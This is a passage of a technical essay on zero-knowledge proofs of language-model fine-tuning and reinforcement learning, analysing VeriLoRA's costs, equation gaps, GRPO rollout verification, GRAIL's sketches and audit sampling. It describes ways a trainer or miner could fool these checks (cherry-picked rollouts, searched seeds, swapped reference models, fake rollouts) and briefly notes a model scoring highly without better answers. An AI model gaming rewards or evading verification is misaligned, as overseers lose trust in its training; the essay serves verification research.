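Neither larger batches nor a frozen base saves any lookups, since every activation needs its own. Attention in Llama-2-7B runs in 32 parallel copies, called heads, and each head applies softmax to a matrix with one row and one column per token. For 1,024 tokens, that makes 33.6 million softmax entries per layer. Each entry has five digits and each digit needs a lookup, for a total of 168 million lookups per layer. Skipping the entries that pair a token with a later one could roughly halve this. The feed-forward block adds 11.3 million activation values per layer.

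Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of softmax entries, so a proving time per example means little without the text length. Liao and colleagues state neither the text length nor the adapter rank.

Some of VeriLoRA's lookups seem avoidable. It uses a table to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another, although the polynomial of a transposed matrix is the original polynomial with its two arguments swapped. It also uses a table for entry-by-entry products, which sumcheck can prove directly. A better implementation could probably lower the measured times without new cryptography.

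### Measured times

Liao and colleagues tested six models on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Proving one training step on one example took between 121.93 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B and 249.38 seconds for OPT-13B. Proving the update of A and B took less than 0.2 seconds of that time. In their charts, the forward and backward proofs each take less than 140 seconds for every model, so each must take at least 109 of the 249.38 seconds for OPT-13B. The backward proof therefore takes about as long as the forward proof, even though it is needed only to find gradients for small adapters.

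Commitment times come on top.

| Model | Commitment time | Commitment size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.87 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 285 s | 165 MB | 1.95 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.23 s |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 299 s | 228 MB | 2.99 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.49 s |
| OPT-13B | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.73 s |

Verification is quick, but each figure covers only one step. VeriLoRA outputs a separate set of proofs for every step and doesn't merge them.

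Liao and colleagues describe their system as about three orders of magnitude slower than training without proofs. Their own figures for the 3B model give a smaller factor, since an ordinary training step took 0.89 seconds:

121.93 s ÷ 0.89 s = 137

Adding the 156 seconds of commitment time raises the factor to 312, still well short of 1,000. For Llama-2-7B, the ordinary step took 1.12 seconds, so even if its proof had taken as long as the slowest one in the test, the factor would be 223, excluding commitment time.

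But the ordinary step may be a poor baseline. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 4N operations per token, 0.89 seconds at full speed is enough to train a 3B model on about 23,000 tokens, far more than a typical example contains. The GPU was probably idle for much of that time, as often happens with a batch of one. Compared with a well-run training job, which processes many examples at once, the slowdown could well approach the thousandfold figure. The ratio of the two measured times, 137, therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the overhead for a real stage.

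### What freezing does save

Low-rank adapter training mainly reduces the work of making commitments. Because the base weights never change, the prover commits to them once and opens that commitment whenever a subproof ends at a frozen matrix. After each update, it needs new commitments only to the adapter matrices A and B, which are far smaller than the base weights.

In full fine-tuning, every weight changes at every step, so the prover must recommit to the whole model each time. VeriLoRA's commitments are additive, so the prover can combine the commitment to the old weights with a commitment to the update. But the update has as many entries as the model, so this saves little. AdamW also keeps two running averages, each as large as the model.

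How much time this saves depends on what the measured commitment times cover, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. In the 2026 version, Liao and colleagues attribute the times to commitments to the model's weights. The earlier version, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same numbers but attributes them to "all relevant intermediate computations". If the 2026 description is right, adapter training on the 3B model spends the 156 seconds only once, while full fine-tuning would spend about that long at every step, or more than four hours per 100 steps. If the 2025 description is right, much of the commitment time recurs at every step of adapter training too, and a 3B step takes 278 seconds instead of 122.

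The lookup protocol requires new commitments to the looked-up values every time, so some commitment work recurs in either case. The proving time may already include this work.

If the base model is public, anyone could compute its commitment and publish it for every trainer and regulator to use, as with Llama-2-7B. This works only if the commitment contains no secret random numbers, which public weights don't need anyway, and everyone rounds the weights the same way. The *zkLLM* code, for instance, commits to the rounded weights rather than the original floating-point file, so a regulator needs the exact scale and rounding rule to recompute the commitment.

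A long proof can also open the commitment to each frozen matrix just once, at the end. After 1,000 steps, the prover has at least 1,000 claims about the same matrix at different random points, and standard techniques combine these into one claim. Full fine-tuning doesn't allow this so directly, because the matrix changes at each step. Liao and colleagues don't describe merging openings across steps.

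### Adapting only the upper layers

A trainer can reduce the remaining 4N by putting adapters only in the upper layers, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest adapter. If the adapters sit in the top 8 of 32 layers, the lower 24 need a forward pass but no backward pass.

There is a second saving when the trainer goes through the data several times. Nothing below the first adapter ever changes, so those 24 layers give the same output for the same example in every epoch. The prover can compute these outputs once, prove them, commit to them and start later epochs from layer 25. If the layers are equally large, the arithmetic per token comes to:

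| | Adapters in all 32 layers | Adapters in the top 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 24 layers, first epoch | 3N | 1.5N |
| Lower 24 layers, each later epoch | 3N | 0 |
| Upper 8 layers, each epoch | N | N |
| Total for three epochs | 12N | 4.5N |

The number of lookups in the lower layers falls in the same way, and lookups matter more for proving time. If every layer has adapters, the prover repeats the lower layers' forward lookups in every epoch and adds lookups for the slopes of the activation function. If only the upper layers have adapters, the prover does the lower layers' forward lookups once and skips the slope lookups there.

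The stored outputs for 10,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each, at a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, take up about 84 GB. The proof must also show that each step used the stored output of the right example, or the trainer could substitute another one. The example has to be exactly the same each time, because different truncation or packing changes the lower layers' output. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, also changes it.

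VeriLoRA puts adapters in every layer. Restricting them to the upper layers may limit what the model can learn, so a company would have to check that its refusal training still works. If it does, this restriction probably saves more proving time than lowering the adapter rank would, because the adapters account for little of the proving work.

### Whether the equations describe the right training step

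A mistake in the protocol's equations is a greater risk than a false proof passing by chance. A lookup argument covering 168 million values accepts a false claim with probability around 2⁻²²⁶. Liao and colleagues prove soundness against a trainer who deviates from the protocol's computations. But if those computations differ from real LoRA training, even an honest trainer's proof will certify the wrong computation.

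One of the printed equations does differ. A layer's output is Y = R + F(R′), with R = X + O. A small change in the attention output O affects Y directly, through R, and also indirectly, through F. The derivative therefore has two terms:

∂Y/∂O = I + (∂F/∂R′)(∂R′/∂R)

where I is the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection. Equation 18, the paper's formula for this derivative, contains only a version of the second term. The identity is missing from both the 2025 and the 2026 version.

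Omitting the identity could change the gradient a lot. Suppose every quantity is a single number and the second term is −0.1. The correct derivative is 0.9, but without the identity it is −0.1. The gradient would be nine times too small and have the wrong sign, so the update would increase the loss. The proof would still pass, because the prover would have followed the equation exactly.

The software may not make this mistake. Equation 18 reads like shorthand for the chain rule. It can't describe the code literally, because it multiplies matrices of different shapes entry by entry. It also applies the activation function to a product involving O, where the forward pass uses R′. In the *zkLLM* code, each residual connection is a separate step after attention or the feed-forward block, and a backward pass with the same structure would naturally add the missing term. Liao and colleagues have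 published their code, and an auditor should check there whether the term is included.

The same check should cover other parts of the protocol. The description of the matrix-product proof sums over all rows and columns without first fixing a random point. As written, the proof checks only that the entries of Z have the right total. In the earlier example, a prover could change the first row from (19, 22) to (20, 21) without changing the total of 134. At the random point u = 2, v = 3, the false matrix gives 105 instead of 100, so the verifier rejects it. Liao and colleagues describe claims at random points elsewhere, so this may just be a mistake in the text.

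The softmax proof has a similar gap. To avoid a division, the prover subtracts a common shift from all the scores in a row before taking exponentials. The right shift makes the results add up to 1. The three listed conditions cover the digit splitting, the exponentials and their products, but none checks the shift. A dishonest prover could halve the attention weights from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.1, 0.05), and every entry would still be a valid exponential. A check that each row adds up to 1, within rounding error, would prevent this.

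The protocol has the prover "compute" the final output and the loss but doesn't specify a subproof for either. The training answers enter the backward pass through the loss, where the first gradient is the model's predicted probabilities minus the correct next tokens. If nothing ties that gradient to the committed examples, a trainer could commit to examples of refusals and train on examples of compliance.

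The normalization of X and R also lacks a subproof. The paper describes it as LayerNorm, but Llama models use a simpler rule called RMSNorm, which the *zkLLM* code handles in its own step.

There is also no equation for the gradient that one layer passes to the layer below. Putting adapters only on the value projections keeps the gradient within a layer simple, because computing it requires the softmax output but not the derivative of softmax. But the gradient passed to the layer below also flows through Q and K, so computing it does require that derivative.

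An auditor can test an implementation by running one step on a small model and comparing the gradients with those from ordinary training software. A missing residual term would be easy to spot, since rounding can't explain a reversed sign. The auditor can also give the verifier proofs with deliberate errors, such as the altered matrix row or the halved attention weights, and confirm that it rejects them.

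The verifier must also run separately from the prover. Sun and colleagues warn that their *zkLLM* code has had no security audit and runs the prover and verifier side by side. They add that the verifier must not use the intermediate values the code saves for the prover. An auditor of VeriLoRA should confirm that its verifier uses only the commitments and the proof.

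## Proving reinforcement learning stages

VeriLoRA takes the text of each training example as given. This works for supervised fine-tuning because all the examples exist before training starts, so the trainer can commit to them. In a reinforcement learning stage, only the prompts exist at the start. The model writes the responses during training, so the proof must also show how each response was generated and scored. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of a complete reinforcement learning step for a language model, although working systems now cover parts of one.

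### One GRPO step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. One step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the model generates a group of rollouts, say four.
2. A reward function scores each rollout. Suppose the prompt is a dangerous request, and a refusal scores 1 and an answer 0. One rollout refuses and three answer.
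3. The trainer compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The result, A = (r − μ)/σ, is the rollout's advantage. Here μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.433, so the refusal gets 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.
4. The update makes the tokens of the refusal more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely.

If the model refuses in all four rollouts, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The statement has to specify whether the trainer then sets the advantages to zero or drops the group.

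An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically computes advantages using a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that GRPO doesn't need this network. The prover therefore has to handle one trained model instead of two.

Proving only the update would be of little use, because a trainer could write the four texts by hand and claim they were rollouts. The step would then be supervised training on any text that scores well. If the scoring rule only checks for "I can't help" in the first sentence, that includes a text that refuses and then gives the instructions anyway.

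### Committed sampling seeds

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a proof system for pretraining, and they list reinforcement learning as open problem OP-11. Extending the system to reinforcement learning would have to cover the sampling seeds, the rollouts, the reference model, the reward and the clipping of updates.

The seeds matter because generation is random. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Most inference engines then add random noise to each logit and pick the token with the highest total, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*:

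token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, gᵢ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. Suppose T = 1, "cannot" has logit 2.0 and noise 0.3, and "can" has logit 1.5 and noise 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model writes "can". Once a seed fixes the noise, the logits and temperature fully determine the output.

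*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives the noise at each position by hashing the seed together with the position. For GRPO, the hash should also include the training step, the prompt and the rollout number. Without the rollout number, all the rollouts for a prompt would be identical and their advantages would be zero.

Under OP-11, the trainer commits to the rollout seeds, but a trainer who may choose them can first search for good ones, as with the training seed. Finding a good rollout seed takes far less computation than finding a good training seed. If one rollout in 1,000 contains the loophole the trainer wants to reinforce, the search takes about 1,000 rollouts, not 1,000 training runs. The rollout seeds should therefore also come from the public randomness beacon.

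### Checking a finished rollout in one pass

Generating 8,000 tokens takes about 8,000 sequential forward passes, because each token depends on the ones before it, but checking them takes only one. A language model's attention at each position doesn't use later tokens, so a single pass over the finished text gives the same logits as step-by-step generation. The proof then shows that each token is the one that its logits and noise select. If every token is correct given the ones before it, that model, prompt and seed could not have produced any other text.

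In ordinary computing, Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this parallel mode at three to five times that of generation. The gain can be much larger for proofs. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole transcript in one pass and reports a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, an earlier system that proves one token at a time. The test used a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and took 0.40 seconds per token.

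The usual sampler is awkward to prove because it needs a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at each position. With Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary, that makes 256 million values per 8,000-token rollout. An alternative sampler needs only one random number per position. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains the random number. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the number 0.62 selects the second token because it lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Inference engines don't use this method because it runs less efficiently on GPUs, but a prover might well prefer it.

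### Discarded rollouts

A trainer can still mislead with genuine rollouts by choosing which ones to show. It could generate 64 rollouts for a prompt and train on the 16 that suit it, and each of the 16 would pass the check.

Honest trainers discard rollouts too. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a training system that spreads generation over many independent computers, produces three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer ranks groups of rollouts and keeps the top fraction.

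The statement should number the rollouts in advance and make the filter a public function of their tokens and rewards. The proof then has to account for every numbered rollout. A discarded rollout needs no backward pass, but the trainer must still prove that the model generated it and that it received the reward that led to its removal. A filter like Templar Research's would therefore multiply the number of rollouts to check by three or four.

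Crashes and timeouts need a rule as well, such as a score of zero. Otherwise a trainer could report any unwelcome rollout as a crash.

### The reference model and clipping

Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the stage. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) writes this penalty as β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL measures how far the trained model's token probabilities π have moved from the reference model's probabilities π_ref, and β sets the penalty's strength.

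If the statement doesn't specify the reference model, the trainer can substitute one whose behavior it wants to copy. With a large β, the penalty then pulls the trained model towards that behavior, whatever the rewards are. The simplest protection is to require that the reference be θ₀, the stage's starting point. In adapter training, that may only mean switching the adapter off. The penalty still requires another forward pass over every rollout. Miahi and Belilovsky leave the penalty out, as does Templar Research, which removes this part of the proof.

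Clipping limits how far a batch of rollouts can push the model. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The update increases the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, so that ρ = 1.5. If its rollout has advantage 1, the expression is min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2. Small changes in the weights don't affect this constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the expression is min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5, and the token still counts in full.

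Proving this takes only a few comparisons per token. But each comparison either passes or fails, so a tolerance on ρ would let the trainer choose whether to include borderline tokens. The statement should also specify the bounds, since some variants use different upper and lower limits, and others compute a single ratio for the whole rollout.

### Rollouts from older weights

When a trainer generates a batch and immediately makes one update with it, the update starts from the same weights that generated the texts. Every probability ratio ρ is therefore 1, and clipping has no effect. The update's forward pass also produces exactly the logits that the rollout check needs, so one proof of that pass covers both the update and the check.

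By the second update on a batch, the weights are no longer the ones that generated its rollouts. In asynchronous training, the weights already differ at the first update. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, specialized engines generate rollouts up to 12 times faster than general-purpose training software, so large systems run generation separately and let its weights lag behind the trainer's. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended lag of up to eight updates. In Templar Research's system, the lag is one window of about six minutes.

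The proof then needs an extra forward pass with the older weights. It can use the commitment from the step that produced them, so the trainer can't invent an old version. But the statement should also fix which version generates which rollout. Otherwise, a trainer with eight versions to choose from could generate eight texts for each place in the group and keep the one it preferred.

Restricting the adapters to the upper layers helps more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. With adapters in only the top 8 of 32 layers, the lower 24 layers give identical outputs under the old weights, the current weights and an adapter-free reference. The prover can therefore prove the lower layers once and prove only the top 8 separately for each version.

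### When generation and training disagree

Even with the same weights and seed, two programs may generate different texts because rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times with sampling randomness turned off and produced 80 different outputs. When they re-ran generated texts with the original seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. At that rate, an 8,000-token rollout could still contain up to 160 mismatches, so it would fail a proof that requires exact agreement.

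Their own method tolerates mismatches and measures how far each token's score falls below the winning score. Over 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separates a model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which makes it strong evidence against a substitution made carelessly or to save money. It is harder to stop a trainer from deliberately steering the text, because 100 positions with two acceptable tokens each allow about 2¹⁰⁰ different texts. An exact proof avoids this problem if the trainer generates the rollouts in the same integer arithmetic that the proof uses.

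Training agents, which are models that use tools over several rounds, creates further mismatches. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Train What You Deploy* that training software often rebuilds token sequences from the text in an agent's logs. If the model generated "un" and "safe" as two tokens, the software may reconstruct them as the single token "unsafe", which the model never generated. The logs also mix the model's work on the task with background calls, such as requests to summarize the conversation. A trainer should therefore commit to token IDs instead of text and label each call as task work or background.

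Rounding can also erase small weight updates, as in VeriLoRA. Miahi and Belilovsky trained with a learning rate of 0.000003. At that rate, a typical AdamW step would be about a fifth of the smallest change that the *zkLLM* code can represent, so it would round to zero. The prover needs to accumulate updates in a finer copy of the weights and use a rounded copy for the forward pass, as in ordinary mixed-precision training.

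### The cost of 16 long rollouts

We can compare reinforcement learning on one prompt, with 16 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each, to supervised training on one 1,000-token example. We assume a model with N weights and the layers of Llama-2-7B, extended to handle long texts. As before, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, and adapter training takes 4N.

| | Supervised example | GRPO group | Ratio |
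|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 128,000 | 128 |
| Operations, with a shared pass | 4,000N | 512,000N | 128 |
| Operations, adding a pass with older weights | 4,000N | 768,000N | 192 |
| Operations, adding a reference model as well | 4,000N | 1,024,000N | 256 |
| Softmax entries per layer in one pass | 32 million | 32.8 billion | 1,024 |

The last row is the biggest problem because the number of softmax lookups grows with the square of the text length. With the two additional passes, the group has 3,072 times as many softmax entries as the supervised example. Choosing the tokens involves only about 4 billion vocabulary entries for the whole group, compared with about a trillion softmax entries for one pass through all 32 layers.

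Halving the rollout length reduces the prover's work more than halving the number of rollouts. Going from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens halves the matrix arithmetic and cuts the softmax entries to a quarter, while going from 16 rollouts to 8 halves both.

### Systems that prove generation

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) built the first system to prove every generated token of a response end to end. Like Wang and colleagues, they certify the finished sequence instead of reproducing the generation process inside the proof. They report proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

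The software's public repository, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, lists slower times for a single server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory. Proving 512 tokens took 7.6 minutes for GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights, and 19 minutes for Gemma 3. The proofs were 10.7 and 27 MiB, respectively. The headline figures don't include the size of the Gemma 3 model, which Google publishes in versions from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

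At 86 tokens per minute, proving the 128,000 tokens in the example would take about 25 hours. DeepProve would also need a different final step, because the proofs Lagrange Labs describes end by taking the most likely token each time, which would make all 16 rollouts the same.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a rate of 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. At this rate, the 128,000 tokens would take about 19 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

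In August 2026, the startup Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100, on a text of 16,000 tokens. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company didn't publish the name of its proof system or anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

These systems prove inference, so with a suitable sampler they could cover the rollouts, the reference model's forward pass and the reward model's scores. The backward pass and the optimizer update would still need something like VeriLoRA's proofs, extended to much longer text and the GRPO loss. Proofs of this training half of the step, and of its link to the inference half, are still missing.

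### GRAIL's hidden-state sketches

Templar Research's GRAIL system uses a weaker check that needs far less computation. Anyone can join its network as a "miner" and earn rewards for generating rollouts, so the trainer needs protection against miners who use a smaller model to save money.

At each challenged token, the miner takes the 32 largest entries of the model's hidden state (its internal values at that position), rounds them coarsely and adds them up with random coefficients. The result is a 4-byte sketch, half the size per token of those in the earlier method *TOPLOC*. A validator runs the same text through its own copy of the model and accepts sketches that are close enough to its own. Templar Research calculates that a random guess passes with probability 0.16% at one position and about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ at 16.

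That figure applies only to cheating miners who guess. A miner can instead generate the text with a small model and then run the correct model over it once, which gives valid sketches. Templar Research observed this attack in its early deployment, and also saw miners edit the first few tokens of a rollout to insert the answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe the general flaw that such fingerprints show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it.

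GRAIL now also checks how probable each token was under the correct model. Suspicious patterns in many of a miner's rollouts lead to a temporary ban. This statistical test can produce false alarms. The validators also need the full weights and check only a sample of the rollouts, sometimes after the trainer has used them. Most importantly, GRAIL checks the suppliers of rollouts, so an auditor who distrusts the trainer would still need evidence about the update.

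### From fixed preference pairs to live environments

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the easiest of these methods to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it with reinforcement learning in OP-11, but on a fixed dataset it involves no rollouts at all. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−βm))

m = [log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺)] − [log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻)]

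The trainer can commit to all the preference pairs before training, as in supervised fine-tuning, but each step covers two responses instead of one. The reference model's probabilities never change, so the prover can compute and prove them once and reuse them in every epoch. Variants that draw new pairs from the model during training reintroduce the rollout problem.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend rule-based rewards as the first target for real reinforcement learning, with tasks such as mathematics and programming. The rule is part of the public procedure, and the proof shows that it gives the claimed score. Comparing a final answer with the correct one is trivial, but running a program's tests requires a zkVM, a system that proves the execution of ordinary software. Refusing dangerous requests is hard to reduce to a rule, so the easiest rewards to prove are not the most useful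 ones for safety fine-tuning.

A learned reward model handles such judgements better, but it adds a forward pass through another network for every rollout. Liao, Xi and colleagues already prove this kind of score in *VRMaaS*. The trainer must commit to the reward model before the seeds are known, and proving where the reward model came from requires a separate stage proof. Even then, the proof establishes only the score, and a model can learn to score highly without giving better answers. Using PPO instead of GRPO means the value model and its updates must also be proved.

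Human ratings usually enter through the reward model's training data. If people rate rollouts directly, they can sign their ratings, which shows who gave each score but not whether the rater was careful or honest.

Live environments are the hardest case because the rollout contains text that no model generated. When an agent runs a command or opens a web page, the trainer could feed it a false result. Wang and colleagues attach a separate proof to each tool result. A zkVM can prove the output of a program, and zkTLS can prove that a particular web server sent a page. Wang's team proved a real coding-assistant session in about 100 seconds. But a zkTLS proof gives little assurance if the trainer runs the server.

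Some rewards can't be recomputed. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to gain administrator rights on test machines. Their best recipe gave successful attempts a bonus for speed, measured by the running time of the model and its tools. A second run on an identical machine would give different timings. They also tried a bonus based on the number of rounds, which a prover could count from the transcript. To check the speed bonus, an auditor would have to trust signed logs or special hardware.

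## What a stage proof costs against proving or checking the whole run

VeriLoRA's timings are enough for a rough budget. Suppose a company fine-tunes a 3-billion-weight model for 1,000 steps with 16 examples per step. At 121.93 seconds per example, proving takes

1,000 × 16 × 121.93 s ≈ 1.95 million s

or about 23 days on one A100. The training itself, at 0.89 seconds per example, takes about 4 hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a price of $2 per GPU-hour in their estimates. At that price the proof costs about $1,080 and the training about $8.

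The company can train first, save the small adapter after every step, and then prove all the steps in parallel. With 23 GPUs this takes about a day instead of 23. A thousand dollars is not much for a company that needs a regulator's approval, so the price is probably acceptable for a stage of this size.

### How far to trust the budget

The budget multiplies a measurement of one example by 16,000. It is realistic to assume that the work grows linearly with the number of steps because, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out, existing training proofs cover every iteration. Their own proposal does not follow this step-by-step approach.

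Proving time probably grows less than linearly with the amount of data in a step. In *zkDL*, Sun and colleagues proved the full training of an image classifier with 10 million weights, and the proving time stayed near 0.84 seconds per step when they increased the batch from 16 to 64 images. But each image adds only one row to the activation matrices, while a 1,000-token text adds 1,000 rows and their lookups, so a language model would gain much less from larger batches.

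In the same experiment, proving steps separately took 6.2 seconds per step, while proving 16 together took 0.84 seconds per step. Larger groups brought no further speedup because the GPU ran out of memory. The speedup came from using the GPU more fully, not from doing less arithmetic. A 3-billion-weight model probably leaves less of the GPU idle when steps are proved separately, so it would probably gain less from grouping.

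The 23 days exclude time for commitments. Committing to the base weights once adds 156 seconds, but if those 156 seconds recur for every example, the total rises to about 51 days.

The time that training takes without a proof is uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning run at 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed. At those speeds, and with 1,000 tokens per example, the whole stage would take 29 to 68 minutes instead of 4 hours. The proof would then take 475 to 1,110 times as long as the training, instead of 137 times.

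Checking the proofs is a bigger problem than the proving time. VeriLoRA's verifier takes 1.87 seconds per proof, or 8.3 hours for all 16,000. An auditor could repeat the training twice in that time, so a usable system has to merge the proofs.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, called Kaizen. After each step, it produces a single proof that covers all the training so far. The proof is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps came before. But proving one step took 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights and a batch of 16. That is more than 1,500 times as long as zkDL took, although the two systems proved training for different kinds of network. Unlike Kaizen's, zkDL's checking time grows with the number of steps.

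### The saving over a whole-run proof

Suppose pretraining takes P operations and fine-tuning takes qP. If every operation costs the same to prove, a whole-run proof costs

(P + qP) / qP = 1 + 1/q

times as much as a proof of the fine-tuning alone. For q = 0.001 the saving is about 1,000-fold. It falls to 11-fold at q = 0.1 and twofold at q = 1.

This assumes that the trainer proves all of its post-training. If the safety stage takes only sP operations, proving that stage alone saves a factor of (1 + q)/s but leaves the rest of post-training unproved. The factor is 200 when post-training is as large as pretraining (q = 1) and s = 0.01.

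Operations don't all cost the same to prove, however. If an operation in fine-tuning costs r times as much to prove as one in pretraining, the saving becomes

1 + 1/(rq)

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower r. When the rollouts come from the current weights, generation needs no separate proof. With full fine-tuning, the trainer then runs 8N operations per token, 2N of them for generation, but proves only 6N. That gives r = 0.75, and at q = 0.1 the saving rises from 11 to about 14. Long rollouts can raise r. Rollouts eight times as long as the pretraining texts involve eight times as many softmax entries per token. If these dominate the proving time, r approaches 8 and the saving at q = 0.1 falls to 2.25.

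A stage proof also saves less when several products share a base model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A developer in that position would need to prove the pretraining only once. If K products have equally large fine-tuning stages, a whole-run proof costs 1 + 1/(Kq) times as much per product as a stage proof, or only about 4.3 times as much for three products at q = 0.1.

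### Post-training's share of compute

Few developers publish enough to calculate q. DeepSeek is the main exception. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. The company later reported using 147,000 GPU-hours to train the reasoning model R1 and its precursor R1-Zero, both from the V3 base model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, it said only that post-training had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

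Other companies have made vaguer statements about higher shares. In July 2025, xAI said it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at "pretraining scale". The marketing firm Digital Applied reports in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that the software company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining the base model.

| Model | Basis for q | q | Saving 1 + 1/q |
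|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Published GPU-hours | 0.002 | About 530 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Published GPU-hours | 0.055 | About 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Company's lower limit | Over 0.1 | Under 11 |
| Grok 4 | Company's description, no count | Roughly 1 | Roughly 2 |
| Composer 1.5 | Second-hand report of a company statement | Over 1 | Under 2 |

The table probably overstates q for R1, because it counts GPU-hours rather than operations. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at only 5% to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, about half their speed in pretraining. If so, R1's 147,000 GPU-hours contain about half as many operations as the same number of pretraining hours, and the saving is a factor of about 37 instead of 19.

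These five models aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the thousandfold saving no longer applies. The stage proof itself has also become more expensive. If a model's pretraining cost $100 million and a proof costs 137 times as much as the training it covers, proving the pretraining costs $13.7 billion. The stage proof costs $13.7 million at q = 0.001, $1.37 billion at q = 0.1, and $13.7 billion at q = 1. At q = 1, leaving out the pretraining only halves an unaffordable total.

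### Re-running the stage

An auditor who has the base model, the data, the seed and the code can train the model again and compare the results. For the 3-billion-weight example, this costs another $8 and checks every step. But the auditor sees everything, including the refusal examples the company wanted to keep private. A company might accept this if the auditor works on its premises and takes nothing away.

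The comparison is simple only if both runs give exactly the same weights. Xia and colleagues achieved this for all 2,100 steps they replayed, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using the same type of GPU and the same software for both runs. On a 7-billion-weight model, their deterministic setup and record-keeping together made each training step take 13.4% longer for texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer for texts of 2,048 tokens. Almost all of the extra time came from forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order.

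Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown, also on a 7-billion-weight model: 1.6% at 2,048 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192. They used eight H100s and chose each deterministic routine individually, whereas Xia and colleagues used RTX 6000D cards and trained adapters. Any of these differences could affect the slowdown, so a company should measure it on its own system before promising an exact re-run.

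### Checking a sample of steps

With ReplayAudit, the auditor replays only a random sample of steps, each from the checkpoint before it. If k of N steps would fail the check and the auditor samples s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 10 samples from 200 steps, the auditor catches one bad step 5% of the time, five bad steps 23% of the time and ten bad steps 41% of the time. Reaching 90% takes 74 samples if there are five bad steps and 180 if there is one.

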